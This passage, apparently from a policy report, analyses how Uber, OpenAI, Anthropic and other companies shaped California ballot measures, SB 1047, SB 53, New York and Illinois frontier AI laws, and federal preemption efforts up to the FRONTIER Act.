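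California followed in October 2025 with a law that lets ride-hailing drivers form unions and bargain collectively while remaining contractors. Proposition 22 originally required a seven-eighths vote in each chamber to pass such a law, but the 2023 appeals ruling removed that requirement. The core of Proposition 22 survived, but five years after it passed, Uber and Lyft accepted the kind of union law Uber had tried to rule out. In return, the state sharply reduced the insurance both companies had to carry against accidents caused by uninsured drivers.

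### The initiative as a bargaining chip

A company can also benefit from an initiative that never reaches the voters. California lets proponents withdraw a measure until the state certifies it for the ballot, so a company can collect signatures, show that it will pay for a campaign, and then offer to drop the measure in exchange for a bill. CalMatters (2026), a nonprofit newsroom, reports that this bargaining happens every election cycle.

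In 2026 Uber backed a ballot measure to amend California's constitution on lawsuits over car accidents. The measure would have guaranteed victims at least 75 per cent of any award, which in effect capped their lawyers' fees, and limited what victims could recover for medical expenses. Lower fees would also have made lawyers less likely to sue companies like Uber. The state's campaign finance regulator, the FPPC, lists $78.8 million in support, all of it from Uber. Opponents raised about $45 million, mostly from trial lawyers, who used some of that money to promote a measure of their own. According to the official summary from the California Secretary of State (2026), that measure would have classed ride-hailing companies as common carriers, like buses and taxis, and expanded their liability for sexual misconduct.

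Both measures qualified for the ballot. Bloomberg Law's *Uber, California Lawyers Strike Deal to Avoid Ballot Battles* (2026) reported that the two sides made a deal in June. On 25 June the California Secretary of State announced that the proponents of Uber's initiative had withdrawn it. The lawyers withdrew theirs the same day. The resulting law ties certain medical charges to the 70th percentile of what providers in the area bill for similar care, according to Advocate Magazine (2026), the trial lawyers' publication. Uber accepted new safety duties, and the reported terms contain no general cap on lawyers' fees. Uber got part of what it wanted for $79 million, but it had to concede more than in 2020 because its opponents could afford a credible ballot threat of their own.

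### OpenAI's child-safety measure

OpenAI also used California's ballot initiative process in late 2025. That October, Governor Newsom had vetoed a bill to restrict children's use of companion chatbots. Common Sense Media, a child advocacy group, had co-sponsored the bill, and OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Common Sense Media responded to the veto with a ballot initiative, and OpenAI filed a rival one. CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's initiative largely repeated existing law, while Common Sense Media's contained new bans. Both provided that the measure with more "yes" votes would prevail, so OpenAI's could have cancelled the stricter one even if voters approved both.

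In January 2026 the two merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would require AI companies to estimate users' ages, undergo independent safety audits and give parents controls and alerts (Common Sense Media, 2026). It would also ban advertising targeted at children and chatbots that simulate romance with them. The attorney general would enforce the measure. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) reported that this replaced an earlier provision that would have let families sue.

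OpenAI funded the campaign with a pledge of $10 million, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding*. Several groups that endorsed the campaign reportedly did not know who was paying for it. OpenAI's role was public, though not prominent. Its *Statement of Members* (2026), a campaign finance form, names the company as a sponsor of the committee. The form also lists a capital contribution of $61 billion, about 6,000 times the pledge, from the entity that owns 99 per cent of OpenAI's operating company.

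LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* describes a letter in which two other child-safety groups objected to the measure. They argued that it defined "severe harms" so narrowly that it left out emotional distress, and that it could shield companies from existing consumer law. John Bennett of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, one of the two groups, also noted that the legislature would need a two-thirds vote to amend it. A rule written for the chatbots of 2026 might then be hard to update. In March, a coalition that included the privacy group EPIC (2026) asked OpenAI to withdraw the initiative.

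The sponsors shelved the measure, and the issue went back to the legislature. On 31 August, legislators passed SB 1119, a bill on the same subject known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after exchanges with ChatGPT. The vote was 39–0 in the Senate and 64–4 in the Assembly, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Newsom signed the bill on 10 September. Under Proposition 22's amendment rule, it would have failed, because 64 votes in the Assembly is short of the required 70.

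SB 1119 contains much of the merged initiative, including age checks, audits, parental controls and alerts to parents when a child shows signs of self-harm. It goes further than the initiative by setting time limits for minors and exposing companies to possible legal liability if they fail to act on a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Because it is an ordinary statute, a later legislature can strengthen it by a simple majority.

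OpenAI supported the bill and may have influenced its final form. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, citing Politico, says that OpenAI's chief executive sought to speak to the governor in the week before the vote. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two had spoken directly that week. On 28 August legislators narrowed the circumstances in which families could sue, and on the same day OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom in support of the bill. Nobody has shown that OpenAI caused the amendment.

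OpenAI had also launched ChatGPT for Teens ten days earlier, with many of the protections that the bill would require. This resembles the tactic that the former congressional staffer described to Wei and colleagues, in which a large company supports a law that mandates what it already does. The law still has substance. OpenAI first opposed one bill and proposed a measure that changed little, but it eventually accepted audits, time limits and some liability. The initiative may have won OpenAI concessions, but the company did not write the law alone.

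### How far AI companies resemble Uber

AI developers meet some of Barry and Pollman's conditions better than Uber did. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, many of them for work or school, and OpenAI could show them a political message as easily as Uber did with its "de Blasio" button. Developers have also grown in legal grey areas. They trained models on copyrighted works before courts had settled whether this was legal, and sold chatbots before anyone knew who was liable for harmful answers. A ruling that required them to withdraw their models would now disrupt many businesses, much as the 2020 injunction threatened to strand riders.

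But Uber needed a particular law changed, while AI developers mostly want to prevent or soften new laws. They can do that with enough allies at one stage of the legislative process, without winning over a majority of voters. Quiet lobbying is also cheaper and carries less risk of a public defeat like the one in Austin. Ballot campaigns on technology have also been rare, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted when OpenAI filed its measure.

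Uber's threat to leave California was also unusually strong because Lyft faced the same injunction and made the same threat, so riders would have lost both main services at once. An AI developer that withdrew from a state over a safety law would lose customers to any competitor willing to comply. The threat would be stronger if all the large developers made it together, but they disagree about regulation far more than Uber and Lyft did about AB 5.

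Users may not take the company's side, either. Proposition 22 promised riders lower fares at the expense of drivers, whom most riders did not know. In the dispute over chatbots, the people at risk were the users' own children, and public attention made it harder for OpenAI to oppose regulation. A company would also find it difficult to mobilise its users against California's frontier AI bills, because a duty to publish a safety plan or report an incident changes nothing they would notice in the app.

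## California's SB 1047 and the laws that followed it

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, California's first frontier AI bill, in February 2024. It passed both chambers by wide margins, and Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. The companies put their objections in signed letters and the legislature kept every version of the text, so for many clauses readers can see who asked for a change and whether they got it.

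### What the bill required

The final text of the bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. The most advanced models of the time were trained with about a tenth as many operations. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) took on the same duties only if it spent more than $10 million doing so.

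The bill required a developer, before training a model, to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol that explained how the developer would test for "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure, or from serious crimes that a model committed with little human oversight. The developer had to take reasonable care to prevent such harms and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of them.

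The bill also required developers to publish a redacted protocol, hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It required cloud companies to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and it protected employees who reported dangers to the state.

California's attorney general would have enforced SB 1047. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the model's computing power, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation. For a model with $100 million in computing costs, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also have asked a court to stop a violation before it caused harm.

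### Which amendments answered which letter

The first big changes to the bill followed objections from the California Chamber of Commerce, and they made it stricter. In a March 2024 coalition letter, CalChamber (2024) objected to a rule that developers judge a model's safety before training it. Developers who could vouch that a model would have no hazardous capabilities were exempt from most of the bill's duties. CalChamber later called this a catch-22, since a developer could not know what a model would do until it had trained it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) agreed in June and removed the exemption, so the full set of duties applied to every covered developer. The committee also made audits compulsory.

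CalChamber also feared that the shutdown rule would hold developers responsible for copies of their models that they had given away. The committee rewrote the rule and announced that the open-source community could "rest easy", but its new definition still listed "a covered model" without specifying whose model it was. The final text added the words "controlled by a developer".

Anthropic (2024) made the most detailed requests. In a letter of 23 July, it declined to support the bill as it stood but promised its support if the legislature made all the requested changes. It wanted the state to require each company to publish a safety protocol but let the company decide its contents. Before any harm occurred, the state would act only against companies that had no protocol, misrepresented theirs or created an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, a company with a poor protocol would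 be more likely to be held liable. Anthropic called this the core of its proposal.

Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, lists the changes on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Several match Anthropic's letter closely:

- Fines now required harm or an imminent threat.
- Courts would weigh the quality of a company's protocol when deciding whether it had taken reasonable care.
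- The Frontier Model Division, a planned new regulator, disappeared.
- So did a rule that developers and cloud companies charge uniform prices.
- Fine-tuning counted only above $10 million, a figure Anthropic had proposed as part of a slightly different formula.

Anthropic did not get everything it asked for. It failed to win 15 days to report incidents or the removal of identity checks on cloud customers, and it mostly failed to win narrower protection for whistleblowers. From the New World, a publication hostile to the bill, complained that Wiener had abolished the Frontier Model Division in name only. This was partly right, because an existing agency took over the division's main powers. The agency's rules for auditors also became binding, which the division's guidance had not been.

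More than one party had sought some of the changes. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, had also objected to the penalty of perjury for false safety certificates and the lack of a cost threshold for fine-tuning. The amendments resolved both complaints two weeks later, but the firm still opposed the bill.

On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill was now "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain, and it did not ask him to sign.

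### Opponents, supporters and what they said about the text

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill on the same day, arguing that frontier AI was a matter of national security for the federal government and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), that the company had not criticised a single provision. This was nearly true, as OpenAI objected to state officials enforcing the safety protocols but not to what the protocols had to contain. As an alternative to the bill, OpenAI's letter relied on President Biden's executive order on AI and on bills in Congress. President Trump revoked the order five months later, and Congress did not pass a frontier safety law in its place.

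Google told legislators that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, as The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported. Meta, which releases its Llama models for anyone to download, said the bill would discourage open release. Eight California Democrats in Congress urged Newsom to veto it, and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi opposed it separately. After the August amendments, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged improvements but still saw substantial problems. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, supported the bill, as did Elon Musk, who owned a frontier developer.

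Some of the opponents' claims about the bill's text were wrong. The start-up incubator Y Combinator wrote that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse" of their software. Wiener (2024) answered that perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so an honest mistake could not be perjury. Andreessen Horowitz argued more persuasively that executives would have to swear to estimates of risks that nobody could measure well, and might list every conceivable danger to protect themselves. The August amendments removed the perjury clause.

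Andreessen Horowitz also claimed that early-stage start-ups routinely spend more than $100 million on training, but its evidence was that several had raised more than that amount. The bill counted only the computing cost of training a single model. The firm warned that progress in hardware would soon bring many start-ups under the law. Cheaper hardware would have had the opposite effect for newly trained models, because the bill covered them only if training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. On a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of just over 10²⁶ operations would cost about $139 million. If the rent fell to $1, the same run would cost about $69 million, and the bill would no longer cover the model.

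Wiener also made a mistake when he assured the firms, in his letter of 1 July, that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe had occurred. The bill did not contain that limit at the time, and even the final version allowed fines for an imminent threat and court orders when no harm had occurred.

The members of Congress objected that developers would have to follow federal testing guidance that did not yet exist. *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply, pointed out that the bill did not require this and that the federal standards institute had published guidance in July. The final text requires developers only to "consider" such guidance.

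The objection from open-source developers was stronger. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, cannot stop strangers from retraining it, but the bill made the original developer responsible for cheaply modified copies. The Assembly committee cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text), while OpenAI said that fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 could begin to change a model's behaviour. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee safety against so much possible retraining. The August amendments reduced the duty to reasonable care and limited it to harms the original model had "materially enabled", but it still burdened Meta more than companies that kept their weights private.

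### The veto

The Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. The Assembly passed the amended version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to it by 30 to 9 the next day. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Governor Newsom's main reason for vetoing the bill was that it sorted models by size and cost. As Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047* summarises the argument, small models in high-risk settings would have escaped the law while large ones in harmless settings faced strict rules. This is a fair criticism of a general AI law, but it is weaker against a law about catastrophes, since the largest models were the most likely to show new dangerous abilities. A size threshold was also a simple way to exempt small companies. The veto dropped the proposed rules for large models without adding any for small ones.

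Newsom rejected the idea that California should wait for a disaster before acting, and asked a group of experts to advise on a better law. Its leaders were Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court; and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had opposed SB 1047 and whose start-up had raised money from Andreessen Horowitz.

### SB 53 and the 2024 wish list

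In June 2025 the group recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. Senator Scott Wiener wrote these recommendations into SB 53, according to his office's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, and Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

SB 53 keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations but puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on new models when they release them. SB 53 drops the earlier bill's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, its shutdown requirement and its duty of reasonable care. An earlier draft required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue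 for a company above the $500 million threshold.

Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not formally oppose it, but asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or agreed to federal testing. The final law allows a small part of what OpenAI asked for, since the state may accept an equivalent federal standard for incident reports. Meta called the law a positive step after it passed. CalChamber and other trade groups had opposed the bill.

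SB 53 includes much of what Anthropic requested in July 2024 and failed to get in SB 1047, but it does not include the liability rule that Anthropic called the core of its proposal.

| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The company decides what its safety plan contains | Partly: the plan had to meet a standard of reasonable care | Yes, within a list of topics |
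| No new regulator | Partly: an existing agency and a new board shared the powers | Yes |
| No identity checks on cloud customers | No | Yes |
| 15 days to report an incident | No: 72 hours | Yes, but 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| No whistleblower rules for contractors | No, though the rules became lighter | Yes |
| Liability after a catastrophe depends on the quality of the plan | Yes | No |

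In its August 2024 letter to Newsom, Anthropic had warned that if the law required only transparency, companies could publish very weak safety plans and face only "the very soft incentive of public disapproval". SB 53 is slightly stronger than a pure transparency law because the state can fine a company that breaks its own plan, but a company can reduce that risk by promising little.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

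While legislators were debating SB 53, OpenAI served subpoenas (legal demands for documents) on at least seven nonprofit groups that had criticised it. One was Encode, a co-sponsor of both California bills. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy delivered papers to the home of Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, who had written the list of SB 1047 amendments in his previous job. Calvin made this public in October and said OpenAI had demanded his private communications about SB 53 with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

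The subpoenas were part of a lawsuit in which Elon Musk was trying to stop OpenAI from converting into a more conventional company. Jason Kwon, the OpenAI executive who had signed its letter against SB 1047, said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding Encode. He called such demands routine in litigation and said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. Encode denied that Musk funded it.

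Kwon's explanation justifies asking about Encode's money and its contacts with Musk, but not about SB 53, which was not at issue in the lawsuit. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI subpoenaed groups such as the Midas Project, a small watchdog that had filed nothing in the case. Joshua Achiam, one of OpenAI's own senior staff, publicly criticised the subpoenas. Nobody has shown that OpenAI meant them to weaken SB 53, which passed anyway. But a small charity has to spend a good deal to answer a demand for documents that costs a large company almost nothing to send, an imbalance the cigarette makers also exploited.

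### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, by 58 votes to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly. This version was closer to SB 1047. It prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same amounts SB 1047 would have allowed for a model that cost $100 million to train.

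Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to act. In New York a governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it afterwards, and Hochul reportedly first proposed replacing nearly the whole text with SB 53's. The deal she announced in December dropped the ban on release, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and adopted California's revenue threshold of $500 million. The bill's sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and gained an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result. An industry-funded super PAC had already begun a campaign against Alex Bores, who sponsored the act in the Assembly and was running for Congress.

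In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic took opposite sides on a different bill, SB 3444. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI supported the bill, which would have shielded frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or caused over $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

Illinois's AI safety bill, SB 315, passed the House by 110 to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Illinois Clears Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes it as largely modelled on the California and New York laws. The main addition is a yearly independent audit, which SB 1047 had included but SB 53 did not. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) gives the fines as up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million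 for later ones. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement a year later, unless federal efforts to override state AI laws succeed first.

### Capture, compromise or better drafting

Carpenter and Moss's test, which looks for public loss, industry intent and causation, gives different answers for different changes.

Several of the 2024 amendments only improved the drafting. The public lost nothing when the bill stopped asking developers to certify models that did not exist yet, or when it made clear that nobody had to shut down a copy they did not control. The limit on fines was a compromise, and the state kept the power to go to court before harm occurred. Anthropic asked for the limit and got it in part, so industry influence is well documented, but it also had a reasonable argument that no one yet knew which safety practices worked.

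The companies' influence on the veto is harder to judge. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz wanted to stop or weaken the bill, and it failed at the only stage where one person could block it. But Newsom had warned against over-regulation in May, before most of the letters arrived, and senior members of his own party wanted a veto. He may have reached the same decision without the companies, or he may have held those views partly because the companies matter so much to California's economy, and the letters don't show which.

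New York's law comes closest to capture. Large legislative majorities had approved a stronger text, but Governor Hochul replaced much of it in negotiations that few voters followed. Culpepper's theory of quiet politics predicts that industry will succeed under those conditions. The changes also removed the ban on releasing dangerous models, which was the provision most directly aimed at protecting the public. Still, Hochul's public reason for the changes was to match California's rules, and the companies' role in her decision is much less well documented than their role in SB 1047.

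Even if industry pressure caused the weaker texts, this would be capture in its weak form, because the public now has safety plans and incident reports it lacked before. Wei and colleagues caution that it can be premature to call a policy captured while it is still being debated. None of these laws is locked in as Proposition 22 was. Illinois brought back the audits less than two years after Newsom's veto, and no member of its House voted against them.

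## The campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws

A developer that loses in the California, New York and Illinois legislatures can still turn to Congress, which could preempt all three states' AI laws with a single act. Since the spring of 2025, large AI companies, their investors and the Trump administration have tried several times to get such an act passed. None had succeeded by early December 2026, and with almost every new attempt the sponsors offered more federal regulation in return for preemption.

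### Why a company might want one rule

A company that wants to avoid strict state laws has to defeat them in every state. Even one loss can be enough to matter, because few companies would train a separate model for a single state. If twenty legislatures take up a strict bill and the company has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each one, its chance of stopping all twenty is about 12 per cent (0.9²⁰), assuming the outcomes are independent. Federal preemption replaces the twenty contests with one. Cigarette makers used the same strategy when they asked state legislatures to override city councils.

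The effect of preemption depends on what Congress puts in place of the state laws. California generally gives a developer 15 days to report a safety incident, and New York gives it 72 hours. If Congress barred state reporting rules and wrote none of its own, developers would not have to report. If it set 15 days as a ceiling, New York would lose its shorter deadline. If it set 15 days as a floor, New York would keep its 72 hours, and states with no deadline would gain one. Without a federal standard, preemption leaves only whatever general law survives, such as negligence law, which mostly applies after someone has been hurt.

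Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that he could hardly imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). His complaint has some merit. A developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so a California rule about training also governs what Texans can buy, even though Texans can't vote in California. Two states could also make demands that no single model can meet, for instance if one required developers to correct outputs that disadvantage a protected group and the other banned such corrections.

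Complying with several state laws costs money even when they are compatible, because lawyers must check the definitions, deadlines and exemptions in each. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* put the number of state AI laws at nearly 100 in mid-2025, with nearly 1,000 more proposed. If complying with one law costs $200,000, complying with twenty would cost $4 million, which Google could easily absorb but a start-up might not survive. Under Stigler's theory, the largest developers should favor a patchwork that hurts their smaller rivals. Their opposition suggests that the burden on them is also real, or that they dislike what the laws require.

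The patchwork argument is weaker against the frontier safety laws than against state AI laws in general. California, New York and Illinois largely copied one another, and a developer that meets the shortest reporting deadline meets them all. Most of California's duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so start-ups are exempt from them. A patchwork is also a reason to have one common rule, which the first attempt at preemption would not have created.

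### The ten-year moratorium

In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into President Trump's tax and spending bill. The bill moved under a budget procedure that requires only a simple majority in the Senate but allows only provisions that affect federal money. Senate Republicans therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on subsidies. The version the Senate Commerce Committee released on 5 June required states to pause AI regulation for ten years to receive a share of $500 million in new broadband funding.

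Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, led the effort. Supporters said state laws were slowing American companies in their competition with China. The opposition included most Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, and parents whose children had died after being harmed online. One of those parents, Megan Garcia, who had sued a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's suicide, wrote that the moratorium would give AI companies a licence to sell dangerous products with no accountability.

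Cruz tried to save the provision through a deal with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. The deal would have cut the pause to five years and exempted some laws, including child safety rules and a Tennessee act that protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Critics pointed out that an exempted law would still have been at risk if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn withdrew from the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, in an amendment to delete the whole provision. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* names Republican Susan Collins and Democrat Ed Markey as further sponsors. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July.

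That margin overstates the opposition. Cruz himself voted to delete the moratorium once the deal had collapsed, and the only vote against deletion came from Thom Tillis, a Republican who opposed the wider bill. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" with Blackburn's support. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, who welcomed the moratorium's removal, also thought it had looked likely to survive a few hours earlier. He objected that it would have taken away the states' power to act without Congress giving the public anything in exchange.

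The defeat shows a limit to the idea that a small group with concentrated gains usually prevails over a large public bearing diffuse costs. Most people would never have noticed the loss of a state AI law, but governors and state attorneys general stood to lose powers. They already had offices, lawyers and access to their senators, so nobody had to organise them from scratch.

### The defence bill

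Supporters tried again that autumn with the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress passes every year. A provision in such a bill gets less debate than a standalone bill, and members who oppose it have to vote against military funding to stop it. This is close to the quiet politics that Culpepper described, except that President Trump publicly called for the measure in November. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) identified White House AI adviser David Sacks and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise as the leaders of the drive, which targeted emerging rules in New York and California.

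Meta, OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had argued for a federal standard that would preempt state laws, according to Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Several texts circulated, and some would have replaced the state rules with a narrow set of federal ones, which was more than the moratorium had offered.

Members of the armed services committees in both chambers resisted adding preemption to the defence bill, although the president and the Republican leaders in Congress sided with the companies. The committee members were negotiating the bill's final text and had little reason to endanger it over an unrelated dispute. On 2 December Scalise conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, and the compromise text left it out.

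### The executive order of December 2025

Trump then acted without Congress, signing on 11 December 2025 Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). The order makes the patchwork argument and also contends that some state laws force developers to build ideological bias into their models and that others regulate conduct beyond their states' borders.

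A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relies on lawsuits, money and federal agencies:

- The attorney general was to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days. States on the list would lose access to certain leftover broadband funds, as far as federal law allows.
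- Other agencies were to consider giving grants only to states that had no conflicting AI law or promised not to enforce it while they received the money.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs.

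The order also asked two White House advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress. Their proposal could not preempt state laws on child safety, most state rules on data centres, or state rules on the government's own purchase and use of AI. These exemptions apply only to the proposed legislation, so the order does not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law.

Opponents replied that none of this amounts to preemption. Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. In July 2026, the FTC sought comments on a proposed policy statement. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the statement would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". But Congress has not created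 a regulatory scheme for AI. The FTC is relying on a general ban on deception, and a policy statement only announces how an agency reads the law, so a court would have to agree with that reading before any state law was invalidated.

The order may have had an effect even without such a ruling. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 act on discrimination by AI systems. Before any judge had ruled, the legislature replaced the act with a version based mainly on notices to consumers, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026. EPIC said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits were probably not the only cause, since Colorado had already postponed the original act in 2025, months before the order. The order did less to deter other states. New York's governor announced the deal on the RAISE Act in the same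 month that Trump signed the order, and Illinois enacted its audit requirement the following July.

### The Great American AI Act draft

In March 2026 the White House published legislative proposals that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, joined by two more members from each party, released a more demanding proposal, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

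The draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use and deploy them. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) sorts the affected laws into two groups. The first, labeled preempted, includes a California law that requires developers of any size to publish a summary of their training data, and part of another that requires hidden marks in AI-generated media. The second, labeled "federalized", includes the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, because the draft would have turned similar duties into national ones. The state rules in both groups would have stopped applying, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the bill itself does not distinguish between them.

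In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish and follow safety frameworks, report incidents and undergo audits, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. They would also have had to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to judge whether their precautions were adequate. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal rules even if the administration in Washington did not. The draft would also have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, whose funding at the time was $15 million.

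Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, responded that the draft turned the existing floor of state law into a federal ceiling. His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it offered too little to justify preemption.

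### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, independent auditing and verification, or incident reporting. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) identifies the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the targets. The training-data law would apparently survive this version, since it does not concern catastrophic risk. States would also keep their general laws, protections for minors and rules for companies and people who use AI. The summary mentions no end date for the preemption, which the June draft would have ended after three years.

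A state might argue from the word "new" that Congress had only frozen the law as it stood, so duties already in force could continue. The clause's stated aim supports the opposite reading, and a court would have to choose between them.

The bill's duties rise with the size of the developer:

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a risk report with each new model; report safety incidents |
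| Large | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit |
| Very large | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending | Hire an independent verification organisation for continuous assessment |

The FRONTIER Act is stricter in several respects than the state laws it would replace. A laboratory with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in past development spending would count as large under the bill, but most of California's SB 53 would not apply to it. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, while the FRONTIER Act would allow $1 million per violation per day, so a month-long violation could cost $30 million.

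The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only on fresh findings. A developer that disobeyed would face penalties of up to $10 million a day for each violation, and wilful disobedience would be a crime. The states have nothing comparable, because New York's governor had the ban on releasing dangerous models removed from the RAISE Act.

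The bill would therefore have given the public much in return for preemption, and its text gives little reason to call it capture. Its weaknesses lie in how it would have worked over time. The verifiers would have assessed the companies that hired them, which could have made them lenient. The sponsors evidently saw this danger, since the bill would have required a yearly report to Congress on the verifiers' independence from the industry. The bill would also have let only the Commerce Secretary, among federal authorities, restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If the secretary chose not to act, states could not have filled the gap with new audit or reporting rules.

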